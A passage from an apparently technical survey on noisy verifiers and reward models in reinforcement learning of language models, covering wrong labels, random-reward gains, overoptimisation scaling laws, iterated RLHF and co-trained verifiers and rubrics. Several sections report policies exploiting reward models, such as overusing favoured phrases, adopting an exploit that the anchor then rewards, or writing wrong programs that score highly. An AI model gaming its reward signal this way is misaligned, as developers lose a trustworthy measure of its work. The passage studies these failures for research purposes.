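Zhu and Kang began with a dataset from an earlier study, which had used wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as labels and found that the model learned from them almost as well as from correct ones. They found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had rejected an equivalent form. They removed these items and trained the same model again on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong labels.

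On such a problem, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose the policy gives 16 answers, of which 4 are right, 6 match the wrong label and 6 are wrong in other ways. The verifier rejects all the right answers and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J is −0.5.

When every label was wrong, the model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on clean labels, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the requested format. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Rad and colleagues' calculation treats each question separately, but habits such as following the format probably carry over from one question to another, which may be why a negative J on every question did not lead to a complete collapse.

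Zhu and Kang describe the process as a confirmation bias loop. The model already favoured the mistakes in the labels, so it earned 149% more reward on the noisy data than on the clean data and stopped exploring alternatives sooner. Compared with before training, it did slightly better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given several attempts at each, so training had removed some right answers that it could previously find.

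They also tested five modified versions of GRPO with half of the labels wrong, and all five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean labels. One version corrected for noise using the true error rates. This correction assumes that every verdict of a given kind is equally likely to be wrong, but here J was 1 on half the questions and negative on most of the others. An overall error rate does not show which questions are mislabelled, so the correction left the updates on those questions pointing towards the wrong answer.

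Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected labels. The noise correction did not consistently help.

### Why random rewards improved some models

If rewards are random, J is zero and the theory predicts no average improvement. But Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points using random rewards and by 29.1 points using correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the AIME 2025 competition problems.

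Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). With a typical limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1, but a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Clipping could therefore strengthen habits a model already has, and Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of program code may have helped it with mathematics. Other model families did not show similar gains, which fits this explanation.

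*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculated an upper limit on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect is too small to act as a learning signal. It found that clipping makes a model more certain of its answers, but that greater certainty alone does not make the model more accurate. Rad and colleagues likewise found that clipping has no first-order effect on the direction of learning when updates are small.

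Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test that could not have been in the models' training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Gupta and Joshi take these figures from a study by Wu and colleagues, who suggest that training on random rewards brings out memorised answers.

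Chen and colleagues propose that the model's strength matters instead. A random reward does harm when it favours wrong answers over right ones, and a strong model produces fewer wrong answers for it to favour. In support, they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well as in Qwen-Math. Their account better explains why a strong model would suffer less damage than why it would improve. The gains are also in dispute, since Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

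*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that neither contamination nor current accuracy is a complete explanation. It used newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model could not have memorised, and two versions of OLMo-2. One was saved at the end of general pretraining, and the other shortly after the developers had switched to more carefully selected, task-focused data. Both versions trained on the same saved answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

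| Source of the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The number of wrong answers that earned a reward was the same for both versions, so it cannot explain why the later version gained more. Mao and colleagues argue that the later version already had abilities it was not fully using. They say that some runs with random rewards can make such abilities more usable, depending on the starting model and the information in the prompt. When they replaced the questions with random tokens, one later version's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics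 problem, but never exceeded 23% without it.

Random updates make individual runs drift in different directions, and the average gains were far smaller than the largest ones. Someone who trains 16 models on random rewards and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test answers to choose it, so the choice adds information about correctness that the rewards did not contain. But this selection cannot explain why the average gains were positive, and the cause of that remains unsettled.

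The dispute makes it harder to judge a filter by the policy it trains. If random rewards can add 21 points to a model's score, a similar gain from a new verifier does not show that its verdicts are accurate. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that researchers also train with random and format-only rewards, use more than one family of models, and test on problems published after the models were trained.

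## Reward models retrained as the policy changes

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy trains, because it learned to score outputs from an early version of the policy, which then starts producing different kinds of outputs. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of familiar pairs of responses correctly and is right half the time on unfamiliar ones. If 5% of the policy's pairs are unfamiliar, the model ranks 78.5% of all pairs correctly. If training raises that share to 80%, its accuracy falls to 56%.

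Training moves the policy towards high scores, so among unfamiliar outputs it favours those that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to one common kind of phrase. The policy kept using such phrases, and training collapsed.

### How overoptimisation grows with distance

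Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its scores. When they trained a policy against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

For reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score follows the formula

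R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. With a = 1 and b = 1/3, for example, it peaks at a KL divergence of about 55 and is gone by about 400.

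Larger policies scored better overall and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score, so in these experiments it offered little benefit over stopping training earlier. Using the proxy to pick the best of several answers, without training the policy, also caused overoptimisation. The gains and losses from this method both occurred at a smaller KL divergence than those from reinforcement learning.

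The same formula fits methods that have no separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimisation therefore seems to come from the fixed set of comparisons. Correcting for answer length, a known source of bias, did not prevent it and may have made it worse.

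*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates the law in terms of a limit, K, on the KL divergence. The gold reward at first grows like √K, so doubling an early gain takes four times the divergence. Beyond some value K*, the gold reward falls. Both the curve and K* must depend on how many comparisons the proxy was trained on, so a limit that is safe with one dataset may be too loose with a smaller one.

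### One round of retraining

Iterated training supplies the reward model with new comparisons from the current policy. Christiano and colleagues did this continuously with their simulated robots. With language models, developers usually work in rounds:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt in a set.
2. A labeller chooses the better response in each pair.
3. A new reward model trains on these comparisons, alone or together with those from earlier rounds.
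4. A policy trains on the new reward model's scores, usually with a KL penalty.
5. The resulting policy writes the pairs for the next round.

If the policy has learned to produce outputs that the reward model overrates, examples of them now appear in the first step, and the labeller can reject them in the second. The new reward model is then trained on labelled outputs of a kind that was missing from its predecessor's training data.

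Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared several ways to run these rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models used to train it had 70 or 160 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. The researchers ran four rounds with eight random seeds for every setup except one, which had four seeds.

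| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all pooled | Pooling did best, and sampling did slightly better than using only the newest |
| Reward model | Newest; average score of all; lowest score of all; averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; average and lowest scores improved substantially at 160 million |
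| Starting policy | Original; latest; a blend | The original was the most reliable |

In the first round, the judge's average score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original kept a positive score even at high divergence, however the comparisons were combined. The gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained in every setup.

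Pooling gives the reward model more data as well as more varied data. By the fourth round, the model trained on pooled data had about 4,000 comparisons, while the other two options stayed at about 1,000. Sampling mixes comparisons from different rounds without adding data, and it was only slightly better than using the newest comparisons. Most of pooling's advantage therefore probably came from quantity. A single round with 4,000 comparisons would show how much of the benefit depends on repeating the loop.

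### Why restarting the policy helps

Policies trained from the previous round's policy often failed to recover from overoptimisation. In the worst setup, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A setup that sampled comparisons in the same way but restarted from the original policy improved in every round, which suggests that the starting policy caused the failure.

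Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. After long optimisation, a policy gives much the same response every time, which leaves few differences for reinforcement learning to use. A restart discards the flaws the policy has acquired and keeps what the reward model has learned from the labels. However, the policy must relearn everything in each round, which limits how far it can improve.

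As a compromise, a round can start with weights partway between those from the start and end of the previous round. With this method, results improved steadily on average, and by more with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

Average scores hid some of the remaining disagreement between the reward model and the judge. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of scores from each, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence. This comparison can still miss errors, because two models can have the same distribution of scores but give high scores to different responses.

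Repeated rounds of retraining are also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues apply the theory of performative prediction, which covers predictions that change the data collected later. In this theory, a reward model is stable if training a policy on it, labelling the new outputs and retraining produces the same reward model. Repeated rounds converge to a stable model if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the reward model makes only a small change in the policy's outputs. The last condition generally fails, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy. Even a stable reward model could be wrong, since it would also fit the labeller's mistakes.

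### What a simulated judge cannot show

The 7-billion-parameter judge makes these experiments inexpensive to run and repeat, but it is also a fixed reward model, trained on an earlier set of responses that the policy moves away from as well. Where the judge is wrong, the smaller reward models learn its mistakes, and the resulting outputs are counted as improvements in the gold score.

The narrowing gap between reward model and judge therefore shows that retraining can pass on a judge's preferences, much as the models in Yi and colleagues' theory converge to the verifier's centre. It does not show that either model came closer to what people want. Unlike the judge, human labellers tire and contradict themselves. A policy can also influence the people who label its outputs. These results may not hold for much larger policies, which may find errors that a small one cannot.

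### Old labels chosen to match the current policy

Collecting new human labels every round costs money. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, instead kept a fixed set of about 75,000 human comparisons and changed which ones the reward model learned from. They paused training, had the current policy answer the prompts, and measured how closely each answer resembled the two labelled responses in style. They then trained the reward model on 2,000 of the closest matches. Training on these matches encourages the policy's current behaviour where it resembles the preferred response and discourages it where it resembles the rejected one.

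The policy was GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 345 million parameters. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged which of two answers was more helpful. The table shows how often the method beat ordinary training, which used a reward model trained on 2,000 random comparisons or on 75,000.

| Comparisons selected for similarity to | Against 2,000, round 1 | Round 2 | Against 75,000, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
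| Both responses | 54% | 55% | 38% | 41% |
| Preferred for half, rejected for half | 50% | 53% | 36% | 55% |
| The rejected response | 53% | 57% | 37% | 55% |
| The preferred response | 56% | 59% | 40% | 41% |

Each figure is based on 1,000 judgements, so chance could shift it by about 3 points in either direction. Most of the second-round gains over random selection are larger than that, though extra training may explain part of them. The results against the larger baseline are harder to interpret, because selecting for similarity to the preferred response did best against the small baseline but lost to the large one, while two other rules gained 18 and 19 points in a single round. Repeating the training runs would show whether gains this large are reliable.

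The selection did follow the policy to some extent, since only 51 to 71% of the selected prompts were the same in both rounds. The labels are also real human judgements, and their errors do not depend on the current policy. But they cover only existing comparisons, so if the policy finds a new way to earn reward, the closest comparisons may match the style of its new outputs without containing the same flaw.

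### Labels from the reward model's own scores

Huang and colleagues' R2M method uses no new outside labels. At each training step, the policy writes a group of responses and the reward model scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become the preferred and rejected halves of a new pseudo-labeled training pair. The reward model also receives the policy's hidden states, the activations that the policy computes as it processes a response. Training the reward model updates only its scoring layer and a small module that reads the hidden states.

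The table gives results with RLOO, a training method similar to GRPO. The dialogue policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the figures are win rates adjusted for length. A smaller model wrote the summaries.

| Reward model | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on existing labelled pairs | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own pairs | 31.0% | 66.9% |
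| R2M with noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% | – |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Without hidden states, retraining the reward model on pairs it had labelled itself improved results on dialogue but worsened them on summaries. Retraining on existing labelled pairs worsened the summary results about as much, so the pseudo-labels may not be the cause. Replacing the hidden states with noise removed R2M's advantage, so the hidden states evidently carry useful information.

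R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on 1,024 held-out pairs from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. The pairs come from UltraFeedback, a dataset of other models' responses labeled by an AI judge, so the test does not measure accuracy on the trained policy's own outputs, where a stale reward model would fail.

In a separate test, Huang and colleagues sorted responses by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model. The average similarity of hidden states was 0.75 among normal responses and 0.67 among exploits, but only 0.45 between the two groups. Hidden states can therefore help separate exploits from normal responses once a person has identified some of each. Nobody identifies exploits during R2M training, and the highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one even if it is an exploit.

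R2M's training loss also rewards decisive scores, which could strengthen such mistakes. As written, this part of the loss uses standardised scores, so it is the same for a ranking based on tiny differences as for one based on large differences. For example, raw scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 give the same standardised scores as 10, 11 and 12.

In theory, R2M has a smaller upper bound on reward error than a fixed reward model. One part of the bound is multiplied by √(1−γ), where γ measures how closely the features drawn from the hidden states match ideal ones. The result requires γ to be positive, which amounts to assuming that the hidden states help. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error.

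Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, give an example of how pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers can go wrong. Two correct answers that differ only in wording score 7.72 and 7.47, so treating one as preferred and the other as rejected would train the reward model to favour one wording. Their method, SAVE, instead compares each score with an anchor, the reward model's estimate of the policy's average score on that prompt. The anchor here was 5.38, so both answers counted as good.

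SAVE trains the reward model to raise scores that are above the anchor and lower those below it. It skips any prompt whose responses all fall on one side, and drops responses that score within a certain margin of the anchor. With the main settings, this margin starts at 1.1 points and shrinks to zero halfway through training. The second half therefore runs without the margin as a safeguard, although confirmation bias has had more time to build up by then.

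SAVE raised average accuracy on six tests of reward models from 76.0% to 77.3%. Further training on existing comparisons gave 76.4%, and SAVE with a frozen policy gave 76.5%, so more than half of the gain depended on the policy changing. With a smaller policy, SAVE reached only 76.7%. Accuracy fell to 68.6% when the group's actual average score was used as the anchor, probably because that average splits almost every group into good and bad responses, even when all of them are good.

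The improved reward model also helped train better policies. On one dialogue test, a policy trained with the original reward model won 51.7% of comparisons, one trained alongside the changing reward model won 53.3%, and a fresh policy trained on the finished reward model won 54.2%. The fresh policy's higher win rate fits Wolf and colleagues' results on restarts, although that policy also had the better reward model from the start.

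### The minimax argument

Wang and colleagues explain these gains with a minimax argument, in which one side minimises a quantity that the other maximises. A policy that seeks reward will find outputs that the reward model scores wrongly, so ordinary training produces the hard examples that the reward model needs. The quantity is

M = reward model's loss on the policy's outputs − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

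The reward model's updates approximately lower M. The policy trains only for reward, but Wang and colleagues prove that a small step towards higher reward also raises M under three conditions:

1. The step increases the reward model's average squared error on the policy's outputs, measured against the true reward.
2. The reward model's loss rises by at least c times that increase in error, for some positive number c.
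3. The increase in the KL charge is smaller than c times the increase in error.

The loss rises by at least c times the increase in error, and the KL penalty subtracts less than that, so M must rise.

Gao and colleagues' curves make the first condition plausible once overoptimisation has begun, and a small β makes the third easier to meet. The second condition is much more doubtful, because SAVE's loss compares the reward model's scores with its own anchor and does not use the true reward. Suppose a good response has a true reward of +2, a bad one has −2, and the anchor is 0.

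| Score of good response | Score of bad response | Average squared error | SAVE's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| +0.2 | −0.2 | 3.24 | 1.20 |
| −2 | +2 | 16 | 0.25 |

The loss is the same whether the reward model is confidently right or confidently wrong, just as the inverted receiver's measured error matched that of a correct one. If the policy moves from outputs with scores of ±0.2 to outputs with reversed scores of ±2, the true error rises about fivefold while the loss falls, which violates the second condition. More training would push the reversed scores further apart.

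The anchor can also make a common exploit look normal. Suppose 15 of 16 responses use an exploit and score 9, while the one honest response scores 6, for an average of 8.8. Once the margin has shrunk to zero, an anchor at that average makes the exploits positive examples and the honest response a negative one.

In iterated training, the labeller's choice marks an exposed output as a mistake. On tasks with checkable answers, the outcome can reveal a verifier's mistakes. SAVE relies only on what the reward model has already learned, which may be enough to correct isolated errors but probably not those that the policy repeats because they earn reward. SAVE's benchmark gains suggest that it corrected some errors, but the benchmarks do not test whether it corrected those that its policy had learned to exploit.

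### Dropping unreliable rewards

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and train the policy on only some of its scores. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that reward models for programming and mathematics were more reliable at high and low scores than in between. They suggest that a familiar correct solution or an obvious error is easier to judge than an unusual approach.

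Their method generates several responses to each prompt, ranks them by reward and trains the policy on a selection. To choose a selection rule, they grouped responses with similar rewards and calculated each group's R², which measures how well the rewards predict correctness. The table gives R² for the starting policy and the share of problems the trained policy solved on two programming benchmarks.

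| Responses used | R² | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.886 | 80.2% | 29.8% |
| Highest-scoring only | 0.454 | 75.8% | 16.8% |
| Highest-scoring half the time, otherwise a random one of the rest | 0.922 | 82.9% | 33.0% |
| Highest- and lowest-scoring | 0.952 | 82.4% | 30.4% |

Using only the highest-scoring responses did badly, probably because the policy had no poor responses to contrast them with. The other two selections did better than using every response. Calculating R² requires knowing which sample responses are correct, so the developer needs an outside check to choose the rule, but not during training.

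R² is only a rough guide to which selection rule is best. It tends to fall when a rule narrows the range of scores and rise when a rule keeps the extremes, even if the accuracy of the individual rewards doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues also report a second value, 0.841, for the rule that mixes the highest-scoring response with random ones. This is below the unfiltered figure, yet the rule gave the best results on both benchmarks in the table.

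Removing unreliable rewards cannot explain the whole benefit, either. On elementary mathematics problems, the mixed rule raised accuracy from 84.1% to 86.2% with a learned reward model, and from 82.1% to 83.8% with a program that checked final answers against the correct ones. Such a program produces few unreliable rewards to remove. Some of the gain may come from choosing among several responses to each problem.

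All three selection rules favour the highest-scoring response, the one most likely to contain an exploitable error. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a wrong program earned a high reward by mixing incompatible parts of two correct approaches, a mistake that was hard to identify even for GPT-4. Dropping the middle scores would leave that program in the training data with its high reward.

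## Verifiers trained alongside the model they check

Dropping doubtful scores leaves the reward model unchanged, and a fixed verifier can become less accurate simply because the model it checks gets better. Gupta and Joshi report a study of a verifier that judged answers without a reference solution. As the generator grew stronger, the share of wrong answers the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%. A likely reason is that a stronger generator makes subtler mistakes. If the verifier accepted 80% of right answers throughout, J fell from 0.48 to −0.03, and training starts to favour wrong answers once J is below zero.

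The study compared different generators rather than following one model through training, so it cannot show how fast a verifier declines in practice. The assumed 80% may be too high. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

Training runs against fixed verifiers have also gone wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of an answer. When researchers rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of its reward gain disappeared. In another case, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 71% to 31% on grade-school mathematics.

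Co-training updates the verifier on the policy's latest outputs. The steps and evidence in these outputs are unlabeled, so each method must build the verifier's training targets from either task outcomes or the verifier's own verdicts.

### Step scores that must add up to the outcome

PRIME, one of the methods in Gupta and Joshi's survey, takes the whole target from outcomes. It trains a policy and a process reward model together on problems with checkable answers:

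1. The policy writes several answers to a problem, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The reward model, itself a language model, scores every token by the logarithm of its probability under the reward model divided by its probability under a frozen reference model.
3. The token scores add up to a score for the whole answer. Training raises this total for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones.
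4. The policy trains on the token scores together with the program's marks.

The reward model trains on new labels from every batch, so it keeps learning from the kind of output it currently has to score. Gupta and Joshi report that a process reward model trained only in advance lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on.

However, the marks constrain only the total score. If an answer with three steps has a total of +3, the steps could score +1, +1 and +1, or +4, −2 and +1. When a policy reaches a right answer through a faulty step, training may raise that step's score too. Over many answers, good steps should still score higher if they occur more often in right answers than in wrong ones. ARCO, a system in Zong and colleagues' survey, similarly requires a model's step scores to add up to the final outcome.

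### Retraining on judgements that agree with the outcome

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, used outcomes in a weaker way. Their policy answers questions about documents of up to 128,000 tokens, where it can guess the right answer without finding the passage that supports it. Their method, EAPO, therefore has the policy quote its evidence before answering, and trains a reward model to judge that evidence:

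1. The policy writes six responses to a question.
2. The reward model reads the evidence from all six and gives each response a score from 1 to 5.
3. The policy trains on a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.1 for the right format, 0.3 for the evidence score and 0.6 for a correct answer. Another language model checks the answer against a reference.
4. Every 20 steps, the reward model trains on its own recent scores, but only on high scores that went with right answers and low scores that went with wrong ones.

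The reward model produces all the labels in the fourth step, and the outcome only determines which ones are kept. This is consensus filtering, with the outcome as the second signal.

This filter works badly on lucky guesses, the problem EAPO is meant to solve. Suppose 10 of 100 right answers rest on inadequate evidence, and the reward model gives five of them low scores and the other five high scores. The five low scores are correct, but EAPO discards them because the answers were right. It keeps the five mistaken high scores and trains on them.

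Lucky guesses seem to have been too rare in these experiments for this to do much damage. Human annotators checked 100 questions that both EAPO and a policy trained only on outcomes had answered correctly. They found the evidence sufficient for 97.3% of EAPO's answers and 92.6% of the outcome-only policy's. The reward model also improved. Given six sets of evidence, it picked the one closest to the reference evidence 69.0% of the time at first and 74.0% after 60 steps.

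EAPO also depends on the policy's reward giving more weight to the outcome than to the reward model's score. With the standard weights, a right answer with the worst evidence receives 0.7 and a wrong answer with the best evidence receives 0.4. Guan and colleagues also tried weights of 0.5 for evidence and 0.4 for correctness, which give the right answer 0.5 and the wrong one 0.6. Average accuracy over eight tests fell from 63.1% to 59.2%, no better than with outcome rewards alone.

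### Votes that the outcome can overrule

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, combined outcomes and votes in a single formula. Their system trains a policy on tasks with many steps, such as operating a computer or playing a text game. The outcome of an attempt is +1 for success and −1 for failure. For each step, the reward model also writes three separate evaluations, each of which ends in a vote of +1 or −1. The reward for the step is

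R = outcome + λ × average vote,

where λ is normally 1. The policy trains on R. Each vote earns R × vote, so a vote gains when it has the same sign as R.

Suppose an attempt fails, although two of the three votes on one of its steps were favourable. The average vote is +1/3 and R is −0.67. Each favourable vote is given a reward of −0.67 and the unfavourable vote a reward of +0.67, so the reward model learns to vote more like the minority. With λ at 1, the votes can shrink R to zero but cannot reverse its sign.

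The published algorithm then standardises the three rewards, which removes the size of R and leaves only its sign. So when the votes are split and λ is 1 or less, the reward model's target comes entirely from the outcome. If λ is 4, the target comes entirely from the votes, because even a two-to-one majority outweighs the outcome (4 × 1/3 is more than 1). Wang and colleagues compared three values of λ for the reward model in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks.

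| λ | Source of the target | Accuracy on steps | Accuracy on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.0% | 59.6% |
| 1/4 | Outcome | 51.8% | 62.5% |
| 1 | Outcome | 55.5% | 62.4% |
| 4 | Majority of its own votes | 57.4% | 60.2% |

Accuracy on steps is how often the reward model agrees with the majority verdict of a stronger language model, and accuracy on outcomes is how well the votes predict success. Training the reward model on its own majority hardly improved its accuracy on outcomes but did raise its accuracy on steps. The second result is uncertain because the first two settings, which should be equivalent under the published algorithm, differ by 3.7 points on steps, more than the 1.9 points between the last two. Either chance produces differences of this size or the code does something that the description leaves out.

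When all three votes agree, the standardised rewards are zero and the reward model learns nothing from the step. The votes split 63% of the time if each has a 70% chance of being wrong, but only 3% of the time if each has a 99% chance. The reward model therefore gets fewer opportunities to unlearn a mistake as it grows more confident in it, even though the outcome contradicts it.

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about the number of votes. Let p₊ be the chance of a favourable vote on a step from a successful attempt, and p₋ the chance of an unfavourable vote on a step from a failed one. With enough votes, the reward model almost always ranks the first step above the second if p₊ + p₋ is greater than 1. Since p₊ + p₋ − 1 is J, the condition is that J must be positive. With m votes, the chance of a correct ranking is at least

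1 − exp(−mJ²/4).

When J is 0.5, this guarantees 90% with 37 votes but only 17% with the three votes the system uses, which is worse than guessing. The real ranking may be much better.

The more serious limit is that the proof assumes the votes are independent. Votes from one model tend to repeat its mistakes, and even separate models make some of the same ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

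The third component that changes is the set of tasks. A second theorem shows that the reward model learns almost entirely from failures when the policy nearly always fails a task, and almost entirely from successes when the policy nearly always succeeds. If the success rate is below 20% or above 80%, another language model uses a summary of the policy's errors to rewrite the task to be easier or harder. The system tries the new version and keeps it only if the success rate moves in the intended direction without overshooting the 20% to 80% range. To check that the new tasks were solvable, the researchers gave them to stronger models, which completed 94 to 97% of them at least once in 16 attempts.

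For programming problems, the reward model writes unit tests, and its target comes from the dataset's trusted tests. Each generated test's score is J for that test: 1 if it passes every program known to be correct and 0 otherwise, plus the share of wrong programs it rejects, minus 1. On LiveBench, a set of recent problems, the share of generated tests that were valid rose from 27.8% to 73.3%.

### Frozen and updated verifiers compared

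A system can outperform its baseline for many reasons, so the most useful experiments change only whether the verifier keeps learning. Wang and colleagues ran such an experiment while keeping the tasks fixed. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran another in *CAFE*, using a search agent that can ask a critic for advice mid-search. The critic learns from pairs of attempts at the same question that went similarly until the agent asked for advice, after which one succeeded and the other failed. Training favours the advice from the successful attempt. Because this choice depends only on the outcome, training can favour poor advice when an attempt succeeds despite it.

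| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Frozen verifier | Updated verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use (RLAnything) | 40.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| Text game (RLAnything) | 39.0 | 51.1 | 55.6 |
| Programming (RLAnything) | 31.3 | 38.8 | 40.0 |
| Search questions (CAFE) | 67.7 | 83.6 | 86.6 |

The first three rows give the percentage of tasks solved, and the last gives the average of two measures of answer accuracy. Updating the verifier helped every time, but accounted for only about a seventh to a quarter of the total gain. On computer use, the extra 1.3 points equal three of the 230 test tasks.

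The advantage of updating the verifier may grow as training goes on. CAFE's agent reached 84.2 with a frozen critic, then fell to 83.6, while the version with an updated critic kept improving. Guan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in EAPO, where progress with a frozen reward model stalled after about 50 steps.

Liu and colleagues also paired agents and critics from different rounds of training. From the third round on, each agent did best with the critic from its own round. The final agent answered 80.6% of questions exactly right with the original critic and 84.0% with the final one. Part of a critic's improvement from co-training therefore comes from fitting the current agent's failures.

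In RLAnything's accuracy tests, the updated reward model judged steps more accurately than the frozen one, scoring 88.7% against 86.0% on computer use and 52.4% against 47.0% on the text game. But the attempts in these tests came from models that had not been through the training, so the results do not show whether the reward model kept up with its own policy. A run in which Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the improved reward model's votes alone provides somewhat better evidence. That policy outperformed one trained on outcomes alone, although outcomes had still shaped the votes.

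### Rubrics that change with the policy

Creative writing and conversation have no outcome that a program can check, so developers often give a judge model a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. A fixed rubric can stop being useful even if the policy never exploits it. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied checklists to responses from before and after 120 steps of training. The share of questions on which every response got the same score rose from 19% to 53%, and GRPO learns nothing from such questions.

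Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, retrain the rubric when this happens. In their method, RACE, one model writes both the responses and the rubrics, and a smaller, frozen model acts as the judge:

1. The model writes a rubric and eight responses for each prompt, and the judge scores the responses.
2. If the scores are nearly tied, the system measures how varied the responses are. It discards a group of similar responses. If the responses differ, it blames the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair.
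3. When enough groups have scores that are both high and nearly tied, the system stops training the policy and starts training the rubric writer.
4. The model writes several new rubrics for each stored pair. A new rubric earns reward if the judge, using it, clearly prefers the response that scored higher before, and loses reward if the judge prefers the other one.
5. When the rubrics' average reward stops rising, policy training resumes.

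The target in the fourth step contains no outcomes or human labels. It comes entirely from the old rubric's ranking of two responses with nearly equal scores, where that ranking is least reliable. Suppose the old scores were 0.82 and 0.80, but the second response was better. A new rubric that scores the first response 0.05 higher receives the maximum reward of +1, while one that correctly scores the second 0.05 higher receives −1. If all eight old scores were identical, a fixed tie-breaking rule chose the order, and the new rubric has to reproduce it.

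Despite this, the rubrics improved on tests where the better answer is known. The frozen judge averaged 49.2% on RewardBench 2 with RACE's rubrics, compared with 46.0% for EvoLM, an earlier method that alternates between policy and rubric training on a fixed schedule. Policies trained with RACE averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM and 70.1% when the original model wrote the rubrics throughout.

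One explanation is that the old rankings were right more often than wrong, so training averaged out some of their random errors, though it would also have reinforced any systematic ones. The timing of the updates mattered too. When Chen and colleagues kept the selection of pairs but switched phases on a fixed schedule, the RewardBench 2 score fell to 44.3%.

RACE has no separate test that a rubric change must pass, since the reward on stored pairs both trains the writer and judges the result. EvoRS does have one. Every five training steps, an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 reads recent responses and their scores, looks for a weakness in the reward system and proposes several repairs. A repair can change the criteria, the way the judge scores them or the way the system combines the scores. The old system and each proposed version then score the same recent responses, which include high-scoring,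 low-scoring, widely spread and random groups. A proposal is eligible only if it meets these conditions:

- It runs without errors on every case.
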